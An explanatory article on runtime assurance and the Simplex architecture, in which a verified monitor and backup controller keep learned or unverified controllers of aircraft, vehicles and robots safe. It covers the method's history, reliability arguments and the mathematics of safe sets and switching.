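# Runtime assurance and Simplex architectures with verified backup controllers

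## What is runtime assurance, and what are its parts?

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of building control systems in which an unverified controller operates a machine while a simpler, verified mechanism monitors it and overrides the controller if the machine is about to become unsafe. The machine may be an aircraft, car, robot or spacecraft, and the controller may be a neural network, a large body of conventional software or a human pilot. In the classic form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a trusted backup when the machine comes close to a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers in many fields have invented the idea independently, under names such as active safety, sandboxing, emergency braking and conflict resolution.

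### The gap that runtime assurance fills

Engineers train controllers from data because trained controllers can do things that a small hand-written program cannot, such as choosing a drone's landing site from camera images. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, concludes that pretrained models let robots do more, but that reliable autonomy also depends on how those models work with sensing, control and computing. The main difficulty is showing in advance that such a controller will not fail at a critical moment.

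Civil aviation is an example of how strict safety requirements can be. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for transport-category airplanes, a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, must be "extremely improbable". This means its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme could demonstrate the figure directly. Calculating a probability that low is not sufficient either, because the FAA treats the number as a guideline and also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

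The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it relies on development assurance, a process in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The software standard DO-178 sets out such a process for airborne code. Machine learning fits this process badly because much of a trained network's behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practices do not cover the learning side of machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) finds that conventional processes have worked for selected learned functions, such as classifying runway signs, up to the middle of aviation's five criticality levels, but that standard verification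 methods are insufficient above that level. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), were still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026.

Researchers have made progress on mathematically proving that neural network controllers are safe, at least for small problems. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six verification tools on 12 benchmark problems in which a neural network steers a simulated system with 2 to 12 state variables. The safety specification holds in eight of the problems, and their own tool, which performed best, proved it in six. No tool could verify the quadrotor problem or the two-dimensional spacecraft docking problem. The proofs cover only a given set of starting states and 20 to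 50 time steps. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds another, that researchers can express only a limited range of properties for a neural network.

### One command's path through the loop

In ordinary feedback control, sensors measure the state of the physical system, a controller uses it to compute a command, and actuators carry out the command. Runtime assurance (RTA) inserts a mechanism between the controller and the actuators. A Simplex design has five parts: the physical system, an unverified primary controller built for performance, a trusted backup controller built for safety, a safety monitor and a switch.

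A single cycle might last a tenth of a second. The sensors supply an estimate of the state, such as position and speed, and the primary controller uses it to compute the command it would send if it were the only controller. The safety monitor then uses a model of the machine to predict the state that command would produce, and checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there. If so, the switch passes the command on unaltered; otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command instead. The machine moves, and the cycle repeats with new measurements. Designs differ in how far ahead the monitor predicts and how it makes the check, but this order is typical. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence.

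The backup controller can be less capable than the learned one. It may only brake, hover or fly a fixed escape manoeuvre, which engineers accept because they can analyse a simple control law. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller supplies the skill but can move the machine only while the safety conditions hold. Engineers also make the two controllers different to reduce the chance that they share a design fault. Running several copies of the same component, a method long used to protect critical systems, helps when one copy breaks down but not when all of them have the same design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that shared faults are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms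 or sensors reduces them.

Names for the parts vary across the literature. The primary controller is also called the advanced, complex, nominal or unverified controller, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 calls it the complex function. The backup controller is also called the safety, recovery or reversionary controller, and F3269 calls it the recovery function. Some papers call the safety monitor the decision module. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "high-performance controller" and "high-assurance controller". "Baseline controller" usually means the backup, but Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names for the primary.

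### Not a proof of the controller, and not an alarm

Verification before deployment aims to prove that a controller's commands keep the machine safe from every permitted starting state. For a neural network, engineers have to account for every output the network could produce over the whole period, and they have to start again after retraining. The monitor in an RTA system checks only one state and one command at a time. Engineers still need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller before deployment, but they can keep these parts simple. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the primary controller changes.

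Engineers can sometimes check a network completely in advance. Christensen and colleagues work on aircraft collision avoidance, where a large table already lists the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations. They train a network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every grid point, and store the entries that the network gets wrong, at most about 3 per cent in the best designs, in a separate lookup table. The combined system is therefore right at every grid point. Most learned controllers have no such table of right answers to be checked against. Machines in open surroundings will also meet situations that nobody anticipated at design time, a difficulty that Zheng and colleagues call a residual assurance gap.

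An alarm also works while the machine is running, but someone else has to respond to it. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot could not hear the cockpit's "pull up" warning or the instructor shouting over the radio from another jet. An RTA system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. RTA differs in the same way from runtime verification, in which software compares a running system with a formal specification and reports violations. RTA needs that kind of monitoring too, but it can also intervene.

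### Which states are safe?

A monitor needs a precise test for "could still keep the machine safe", and the obvious one is wrong. Throughout their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a vehicle driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position 0 and the vehicle is at position x1, a negative number, so its distance from the wall is −x1. Its speed towards the wall is x2. It can accelerate at any rate between −1 and 1, where −1 is full braking. The units here are metres and seconds.

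The safety requirement is that the vehicle must not hit the wall. The constraint set is the set of all states that satisfy this requirement at the present moment, here all states with x1 no greater than 0. It includes states that lead to a collision. For example, a vehicle half a metre from the wall and approaching it at motorway speed is in the constraint set, even though it cannot avoid hitting the wall.

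What matters is whether the vehicle can stop. Under full braking from speed x2 it comes to rest after x2 seconds and covers x2²/2 metres on the way. It stops in time if the distance −x1 is at least x2²/2, which is the same as

−2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

At a distance of 2 metres the highest speed that passes this test is 2 metres per second, and a vehicle at that speed comes to rest exactly at the wall. At 2.5 metres per second it would need 3.125 metres. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from that moment on, it reaches the wall one second later, still moving at 1.5 metres per second. The collision was inevitable while the vehicle was 2 metres away and, by the standard of the constraint set, in perfect order. (When x2 is zero or negative the vehicle is standing still or moving away, and any position in front of the wall will do.)

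The states that pass the stopping test form a forward invariant set under full braking, meaning that a vehicle that can stop now can still stop at every later moment if it brakes fully. In general, a set S is forward invariant under a control law if the system, once inside S, never leaves it while that law is applied. In symbols, if x(t) is the state at time t, then x(t₀) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ t₀. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies entirely within the constraint set.

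A safe set therefore depends on the control law as well as the machine. If the designers choose a gentler backup that never brakes harder than 0.5, the stopping distance doubles to x2², and the highest safe speed at 2 metres from the wall falls from 2 to about 1.41 metres per second. At that distance, speeds between those two are safe with the hard-braking backup but unsafe with the gentle one. The largest safe set that any permitted control law can achieve is called the viability kernel. Full braking stops this vehicle soonest, so the stopping test above describes its viability kernel exactly. For more complicated machines, the kernel is usually very hard to compute, so designers settle for a smaller set that they can show is safe.

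Using these sets, the monitor can check a command with a short calculation. Suppose the vehicle is still safe, 2 metres from the wall and approaching it at 1.9 metres per second, and the primary controller commands full acceleration for the next tenth of a second. The monitor predicts that the vehicle would then be 1.805 metres from the wall, moving at 2.0 metres per second, and would need 2.0 metres to stop. It therefore rejects the command, and the backup brakes instead. After a tenth of a second of braking, the vehicle is 1.815 metres from the wall, moving at 1.8 metres per second, and needs 1.62 metres to stop.

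### Why the primary controller can stay a black box

The central claim of runtime assurance is that engineers can argue for the safety of the whole system without analysing the primary controller. The argument is an induction over control cycles. Suppose a cycle begins with the vehicle in the safe set. The monitor passes the primary controller's command only if the command keeps the vehicle in that set. Otherwise the backup acts, and the vehicle stays in the safe set because the set is forward invariant under the backup. The next cycle therefore also begins in the safe set, as does every cycle after it.

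This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the controller could be a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues state the claim in its strongest form, that a properly assured mechanism guarantees safety for the entire system and for all time, whatever the primary controller. The guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the safe set, the sensors and the model are accurate enough, and the monitor, switch and backup work correctly and on time. Jäger and colleagues offer some experimental support from path-following mobile robots. Their Simplex design kept the system safe when they injected faults, and it shielded a controller trained by behavioural cloning (imitating examples).

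Runtime assurance suits a regulator that wants to fit AI into its existing rules, because the monitor and the backup can go through ordinary certification even if the learned controller cannot. One principle of the FAA's roadmap for AI is to use existing aviation safety requirements, and the FAA (2024) lists runtime assurance under "Safety for AI" in its slides on the roadmap.

The quality of the primary controller still matters with RTA. If the primary controller were a random number generator, a good monitor would keep the vehicle safe, but the vehicle would be useless. Hobbs and colleagues want RTA to add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller, not to replace it. They also note that RTA adds components that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and creates more openings for a cyberattack. They advise leaving RTA out if a simple controller can meet the requirements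 or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They consider it appropriate when a safety-critical or mission-critical function requires a complex controller, and neither testing nor analysis is enough to certify that controller.

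## Where did the Simplex architecture come from?

Simplex began as a way to replace control software while a machine was running. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense sponsors, first developed it in the early 1990s for feedback controllers and radar. Factories and the armed forces kept running outdated software because stopping their systems was expensive and a faulty change could be disastrous.

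### Upgrading a plant that cannot stop

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, tell the story of a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The software change was small, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down and cost thousands of dollars.

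The standard way to protect critical systems was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that voting leads to an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

They solved this by checking how the physical machine behaves instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. They called two controllers "analytically redundant" if both meet the same requirements, even when their commands differ. An airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin are analytically redundant in this sense, because either can keep the passengers alive. Simplex therefore allows a new controller to send commands that the old one would never have sent, as long as the machine stays within its limits.

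### The pendulum demonstration

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced on a cart, and it falls unless the cart keeps moving to stay underneath it. Sha and colleagues controlled one from a personal computer and invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software while the rod was balancing. The audience could insert any bug they liked into the new controller. The 1995 report describes how Simplex replaces one controller with another:

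1. The system starts the new program while the old controller carries on working.
2. The new program receives sensor data and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits for the new program's output to settle.
4. The system turns off the old controller's output and turns on the new one's.

This trial run can expose a program that crashes immediately, but some bugs show up only later, for example when the cart nears the end of its track. A trusted safety controller therefore stays ready after the handover. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) explains how the prototype decides when to use it. The software estimates the rod's angle and the cart's position and compares them with two limits, one inside the other. The outer limit marks how far the rod and cart can go before the rod falls. The new program keeps control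 only while the pendulum stays within the inner limit.

If someone reverses a sign in the program, the cart moves away from the falling rod instead of towards it. The rod tilts further with each control cycle until it crosses the inner limit. The safety controller then takes over and uses the margin between the two limits to drive the cart back under the rod.

A bug can also make a program overwrite memory that belongs to other software, or get stuck in a loop and use up the processor's time. Simplex normally ran each subsystem in its own region of memory, and it could give the safety controller a higher priority so that a program stuck in a loop could not delay it.

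A second prototype used three computers to guard against faults in the hardware and operating system. One computer controlled the machine while the other two watched and could vote to replace the controlling computer if the machine broke the agreed limits. Sha and colleagues proved that the replacement would happen within twice the group's longest sampling period after a violation became detectable. The design could withstand an attacker with full administrator rights on one computer.

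Sha's group later put a pendulum online under the name Telelab. According to Foo's class slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, users could submit control programs over the web, including deliberately buggy ones, and watch the result on video. When control deteriorated, Telelab took over and kept the rod upright.

These demonstrations showed that the mechanism worked on a small, well-understood machine, but they did not measure how often it would fail. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) moved closer to industrial use by applying Simplex to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in chip making.

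### Sha's case for a simple core

By 2001 Sha was at the University of Illinois and had turned the method into a general argument about software. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. According to Foo's summary, Sha concluded that having a simple, reliable core that can guarantee the critical functions matters more than the amount of diversity.

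Sha illustrated this with sorting. Quicksort is fast but harder to verify than Bubblesort, which is simple and usually slow. A system can sort a list with Quicksort and then pass the result through Bubblesort, which corrects any items left out of order. If the list is already sorted, Bubblesort only has to confirm the order, which takes little time. However, the simple component protects only the property it was designed to protect. Lee Pike (2009) pointed out in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* that a faulty Quicksort might delete or alter some of the items, and Bubblesort would still produce a perfectly ordered list.

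Sha based his model on three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the obvious ones, and every budget is finite. By complexity he meant logical complexity, the number of steps needed to verify a program, as opposed to the number it takes to run. A simple formula that fits the postulates is

R(t) = e^(−k·C·t/E),

where R(t) is the probability that the software runs without failure for a time t, C is its complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

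The formula can be used to compare designs that cost the same. One alternative is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. Another is the recovery block, in which the system tries one version after another until a result passes an acceptance test. With three versions, each team gets a third of the budget, so each version fails three times as often as a single version built with the whole budget.

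*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, sets exercises about a component that fails after ten years on average. The table uses that component and gives the probability of getting through one year without a failure. The middle column uses Sha's formula, while the last column assumes that the failure rate falls only with the square root of the effort.

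| Design, with the same total budget | Sha's formula | Square-root version |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Three versions with majority voting | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Three versions with a perfect acceptance test | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, with half the budget each and perfect switching | 99.6% | 99.8% |

For the design with a simple backup, the figure is the probability that the critical function survives, even if the machine loses its better performance.

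### How well the model holds up

The argument for a simple backup is stronger than the argument against voting. The backup design ranks first in both columns, but voting does worse than a single version in one column and better in the other. The square-root form also fits Sha's postulates, so the postulates alone don't determine whether it is better to write one version or three.

By Sha's formula, a single version is more reliable than three versions with voting only if its reliability is below about 95.6 per cent. Foo therefore overstates the result of Sha's comparison in reporting that a single version does better "nearly all the time". If a single version failed in 1,000 out of a million missions, for example, the voting system would fail in about 27. Safety-critical software has to be far more than 95.6 per cent reliable, so a limited budget is a weak argument against using voting there.

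However, the figure of 27 depends on the three versions failing independently. Sha granted this assumption to make the comparison fair, but warned that it is hard to achieve in practice. Pike recounts that John Knight and Nancy Leveson discredited the assumption with an experiment they published in 1986. If all three versions shared a tenth of their failures, the voting system would fail in about 320 missions out of a million. That is still better than a single version, but about twelve times as many failures as if the versions failed independently. Pike likewise concludes that N-version programming improves reliability, but by too little to be worth the cost compared with other methods.

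The result for the simple backup depends on perfect switching. If the monitor missed one in ten of the complex version's failures, one-year reliability under Sha's formula would drop from 99.6 to 97.9 per cent, or about six times as many failures. The recovery block also does well in the table, even though none of its versions is simple, because the model assumes its acceptance test is perfect. A Simplex design therefore depends at least as much on a good monitor as on a simple backup.

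The formula also treats failures as random events that occur at a constant rate. But software fails on particular inputs, so a bug that only a steep turn can trigger may stay hidden for years on one route and appear daily on another. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) raises this objection to time-based models in general, noting that the same software is likely to differ in reliability under different patterns of use. Sha's formula is useful for comparing designs, but it cannot show that a particular system meets civil aviation's target for catastrophic failures.

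### The Boeing 777

Sha used the Boeing 777 as his aviation example of keeping a machine within an envelope that a simple, reliable controller establishes. According to Foo, the airliner's flight control system has three parallel channels, each with three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. The software includes two controllers, a sophisticated new primary and a secondary based on the older Boeing 747. Basing the secondary on the 747 also fits Sha's definition of complexity, in which reusing an existing component adds none.

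The 777 is a better example of a proven fallback than of a Simplex monitor. According to Air Facts Journal, the aircraft switches to its secondary mode after a problem such as unreliable air data, and the flight computers process the data in a simplified way. If all the flight computers fail, or the pilots disconnect them, the aircraft reverts to a direct mode. A Simplex monitor would also switch if working computers with good data were steering the aircraft out of its safe region.

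### From upgrades to learned controllers

Engineers soon used Simplex for more than upgrades. Crenshaw describes a model submarine, built for the US Navy, that rose and sank in a five-foot tank. Its designers wanted it to keep working despite bad commands and faults in software, hardware and the network. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex for security after the Stuxnet worm showed that attackers could reach industrial control systems.

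By 2001, Sha would allow hard-to-verify technologies, including neural networks, in the high-performance controller, according to Foo's slides. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, describe a Simplex design whose primary controller may contain deep neural networks. The basic structure has survived, but several assumptions that were reasonable for upgrades are harder to defend for learned controllers.

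In the 1995 design, Sha and colleagues expected engineers to relax some of the runtime checks as they gained confidence in a new component. Engineers may never gain that confidence in a learned controller, in which case the monitor has to stay for as long as the controller is in use.

An upgrade also comes with a backup, the version it replaces, which may have been in service for years. A network that does something no earlier software could do has no predecessor, so engineers have to design a backup and prove that it works. Maderbacher and colleagues object that the original Simplex papers, and many recent ones, assume that the backup is verified and the switching is correct. Their method starts from a chosen set of states and calculates every state the machine could reach under the backup, continuing until no new states appear. It then checks that none of these states violates the safety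 requirements.

Sha assumed that the backup, which gives up performance for stability, could usually handle a wider range of states than the primary controller, so he did not expect it to restrict a good primary. Maderbacher and colleagues find that the range engineers can prove safe is often much smaller than the true safe range, because approximation errors build up during the calculation. The monitor then interrupts the primary controller when there is no danger. To reduce these interruptions, their system runs further checks during operation and enlarges the proven range whenever it can verify that the backup could handle the additional states.

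Physical damage is a problem for both old and new uses of Simplex. A software bug leaves the machine unchanged, so the backup's model of it remains valid. But Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, and that the original Simplex design may then no longer work. Other researchers have changed parts of the architecture. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture* (Bak, 2009) develops System-Level Simplex, which puts the trusted parts on separate hardware. Neural Simplex retrains the primary controller during operation, and Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified backup.

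## When must control be taken from the primary controller?

A safety monitor must take control from the primary controller before the machine enters a state from which the backup controller could not keep it safe. Taking control earlier than that wastes the primary controller's abilities.

Let F(x, u) be the state that the machine reaches one control cycle after state x if it receives the command u. Let S be a safe set for the backup controller, also called its recoverable region. In each cycle the monitor takes the primary controller's proposed command, u_p, and applies this rule:

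- if F(x, u_p) lies in S, send u_p;
- otherwise, send the backup's command, u_b(x).

Hobbs and colleagues call the trial calculation a probe step. The monitor tests the predicted state because a test of the present state might detect a problem only after the machine has left S, when the backup is no longer guaranteed to bring it back.

If the machine starts in S, this rule keeps it in S at every later cycle, by induction. From any state x in S, the monitor accepts the primary controller's command u_p only if the next state F(x, u_p) is in S. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller takes over, and the next state F(x, u_b(x)) is in S because S is forward invariant under the backup.

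The machine must also stay safe during each cycle. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) models a violation as a condition that the machine can never leave, so a check at the end of a cycle also detects any violation that occurred during it.

The proof holds for any safe set S, however small. But a small S makes the monitor reject many harmless commands, so most research on switching aims to make S large while keeping the test fast.

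### What a tenth of a second costs

In the wall example, the vehicle can stop in time as long as h = −2·x1 − x2² is not negative, where −x1 is its distance from the wall and x2 its speed. Hobbs and colleagues simulate it starting at rest, 1.75 metres from the wall, with a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. After t seconds the vehicle is moving at t metres per second and has covered t²/2 metres, so

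h = 3.5 − 2t².

This reaches zero after 1.32 seconds. The vehicle is then halfway to the wall and needs all of the remaining 0.875 metres to stop. An ideal monitor would switch at that instant.

If the brakes come on a tenth of a second later, the vehicle is 0.74 metres from the wall and moving at 1.42 metres per second. It needs 1.01 metres to stop, 0.27 metres more than it has, so it hits the wall at about 0.74 metres per second.

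The same calculation gives the margin for any delay τ. During the delay the vehicle keeps accelerating, so its position changes from x1 to x1 + x2·τ + τ²/2 and its speed from x2 to x2 + τ. Putting these into the formula for h gives

h after the delay = h before the delay − (4·x2·τ + 2τ²).

The monitor must therefore switch while h is still at least 4·x2·τ + 2τ². Half of this margin covers the distance the vehicle travels during the delay, and the other half covers the longer stopping distance at its higher speed. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the monitor must switch after 1.22 seconds, when the vehicle is about a metre from the wall. The delay has to include the time for sensing, computing and building up braking force. The margin grows with speed, so a fixed margin that is large enough at walking pace may be too small on a motorway.

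Some monitors use a fixed margin ε and engage the backup when h(x) ≤ ε. Equation 23 in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial reverses the inequality, giving h(x) ≥ ε, and the simulation-based condition after it has the same error. As printed, Equation 23 would engage the backup deep inside the safe set and leave the primary controller in charge at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup should engage near the boundary, where h is small, so they clearly meant ≤.

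A probe step already allows for one more cycle of acceleration. If the monitor checks ten times per second and there is no other delay, it accepts the command at 1.2 seconds and rejects it at 1.3 seconds, and the vehicle stops 6 centimetres short of the wall.

### Computing the region in advance

For machines without a formula as simple as the stopping test, engineers can still work out a provably safe set before the machine runs.

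The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number V. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls while the backup operates, as a pendulum's energy falls through friction. If V starts at or below some level c, it stays at or below c. The states with V ≤ c therefore form a safe set if they all lie in the constraint set.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a mass on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. They use

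V = 1.2·x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + 1.1·x2²,

which changes at the rate −0.2·x1² − 2·x2² and so always falls until the mass comes to rest. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. By direct calculation, about 94 per cent of the square is actually safe. A monitor that relied on the ellipse would therefore reject about a quarter of the safe states.

For a linear model, engineers can write V as xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that fixes the shape of the ellipse or, with more variables, the ellipsoid. The search for P then becomes a set of linear matrix inequalities, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* uses them to find a backup controller and the largest ellipsoid that it can keep safe. It also adds a deadline, because earlier methods often guaranteed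 only that the machine would recover eventually. The deadline enters through the condition

(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) < (1 − α)P,

where A and B describe the machine and K is the backup's control gain. The condition means that V shrinks by at least a fraction α in every cycle. If the machine has to reduce its deviation to 2 per cent within 20 cycles, for example, V has to shrink by about 32 per cent per cycle. The guarantee holds for the linear model, which usually describes the real machine well only near one operating point.

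A barrier certificate has weaker requirements than a Lyapunov function because the machine need not settle anywhere. The function must be non-negative at the starting states, negative at the unsafe states, and unable to fall below zero while the backup operates. In the wall example, h is such a function, since full braking keeps it constant until the vehicle stops. Software can search for barrier certificates automatically if polynomials describe the machine's motion, but Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

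Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the forbidden states. A computer divides the state space into a grid and calculates from which grid points the machine can still avoid those states. The calculation can allow for the worst possible disturbance. This method can closely approximate the boundary of the viability kernel, whatever its shape, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

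Jäger and colleagues combine two methods for a robot that follows a path. They prove that a small ellipsoid of states is safe, then calculate from which other states the backup is certain to reach it. They do this separately for different ranges of path curvature, because a region that has to work for both left and right bends is much smaller than one for the bend ahead. During operation, the monitor uses only the regions that match the path ahead. The advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. Over 81,749 control cycles on the robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

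### Simulating the backup in every cycle

A monitor can also test just the state predicted by the probe step, without a complete map of the safe states. It simulates the backup from that state. The state passes if the simulated machine stays within the constraint set and ends in a backup set, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely, such as standstill. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore establish safety for all time. For example, a vehicle approaching the wall at 2 metres per second needs only a two-second simulation.

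For the mass on a spring, engineers can use the ellipse as the backup set and accept any state from which the simulated mass reaches it without leaving the permitted square. With a long enough simulation, the monitor accepts nearly all the safe states instead of about three-quarters of them. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as a trade-off between work before operation and work during it.

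Simulation is also better suited to changing surroundings. If a new obstacle appears, the monitor adds it to the next simulation, whereas a region computed in advance may need a fresh proof. But a simulation calculates only a finite number of points along the path, and the machine could leave the constraint set between two of them. Engineers can use smaller time steps or tighten the constraints enough to account for motion between points.

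### From a single path to a tube

A simulation predicts one path, but wind, slopes and imperfect brakes can make the real machine follow a different one. Suppose a disturbance can push the vehicle in the wall example towards or away from the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.1 metres per second squared. Full braking then slows it at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from 2 metres per second now ranges from 1.82 to 2.22 metres, instead of being exactly 2 metres. The highest safe speed at 2 metres from the wall falls from 2 to 1.90 metres per second.

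The set of possible states widens as the prediction gets longer. In this example, the possible positions span 10 centimetres after one second and 40 centimetres after two. Plotted over time, these positions form a tube around the predicted path. The monitor may accept a command only if the whole tube stays within the constraint set and its end lies entirely within the backup set. The backup controller must also be able to keep the machine in that set under every permitted disturbance. With these changes, the induction works as before.

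Computers can rarely calculate the tube exactly, so they enclose it in simple shapes such as boxes. The enclosure must contain the whole tube, so it is usually too large, and the excess can build up. For example, if a square turns through 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. Turning that box another 45 degrees and enclosing it doubles the area again. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 256 times as large. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it makes a monitor reject safe commands. Jäger and colleagues reduce the effect with Taylor models, which approximate the set's curved shape with a polynomial and add a small interval for the remaining error.

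Some methods are fast enough to run inside the control loop. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that finds an enclosing box with a single simulation of a system that has twice as many variables. More precise methods for nonlinear machines usually take too long, and it is hard to guarantee that they will finish within a control cycle. If a calculation runs late, the machine can follow the last path the monitor verified until it reaches the backup set.

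In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) work out how far ahead such a monitor has to check. Their barrier function is a neural network. Verifying it over the whole state space would take a lot of computation, so the monitor verifies it only in the region that the machine could reach in the near future. The look-ahead has to cover the time that the fail-safe needs plus two observation intervals, one for the current calculation and one for the next. If a vehicle takes two seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every tenth of a second, the look-ahead has to be 2.2 seconds. The vehicle then still has its full two seconds to stop if the next calculation finds a problem. They prove that this timing is sufficient as long as each calculation finishes within one interval, and they demonstrate the monitor on a satellite rendezvous. The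 monitor can trigger a fail-safe, but designers still have to supply one that works.

The table compares the three kinds of test.

| | Region computed in advance | One simulated path per cycle | One computed tube per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work during operation | Very little | A short simulation | Heavy, and hard to limit in time |
| Main cause of needless switching | Simple shapes, and one region for all conditions | Safety margins added to the constraints | Boxes larger than the true set |
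| Effect of model error | The whole region may be wrong | Errors grow with the length of the prediction | Safe if the error stays within the assumed bounds |
| New obstacle | May need a new proof | Added to the next simulation | Added to the next calculation |

### How model error moved the switching point on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of an imperfect model. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They first simulated it with the equations they had used for the proof, and reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Looking one cycle ahead was enough, as the theory predicts. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path.

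The next tests used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise. With the same one-cycle look-ahead, the simulated robot strayed as far as 3.3 metres, and the physical robot as far as 11.4 metres. Looking ten cycles ahead, or half a second, kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions with a single backup controller. Looking fifteen cycles ahead kept it within 0.69 metres in every test.

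Like the delay margin in the wall example, the longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the mathematical proof no longer covers the result. They suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration in the advance calculation instead.

Their monitor can also use two backups, a faster one and a slower one with a larger recoverable region. It accepts the primary's command if either backup could recover. In the idealised simulation, this let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two backups on their own. On the physical robot with a ten-cycle look-ahead, however, this small extra freedom left too little margin, and the robot broke the 1-metre limit in three of 43 interventions.

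### Regions that grow during operation

The primary controller may visit only a small part of the states that are safe but not yet proved so. In 2023 Maderbacher and colleagues, a group led from Graz University of Technology, therefore proposed extending the proven region only where the primary controller tries to go. When a command would take the machine outside the known region, their system does the following:

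1. It predicts the state that the command would produce and draws a box around it.
2. It calculates every state that the machine could reach from the box under the backup.
3. If all the paths lead safely into the known region, or settle into a new set that the machine never leaves, it adds these states to the region and accepts the command.
4. If the proof fails, it switches to the backup.

Every added state either leads into the known safe set or belongs to a new one, so the enlarged region is also a safe set. If the computer cannot finish the proof in time, the system can switch to the backup first and use the result later.

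In a simulated test of the method, a racing car's primary controller follows waypoints around a Formula 1 track, while the backup steers towards the centre line and stops the car. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each extension took less than a second, and a check without an extension took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps needed only about 40 each, because the car kept returning to states the system had already proved safe.

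A larger box covers more states if the proof succeeds, but the proof is more likely to fail. Over 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the smallest box led to 2,945 extensions and 123 switches to the backup, while a box four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 switches.

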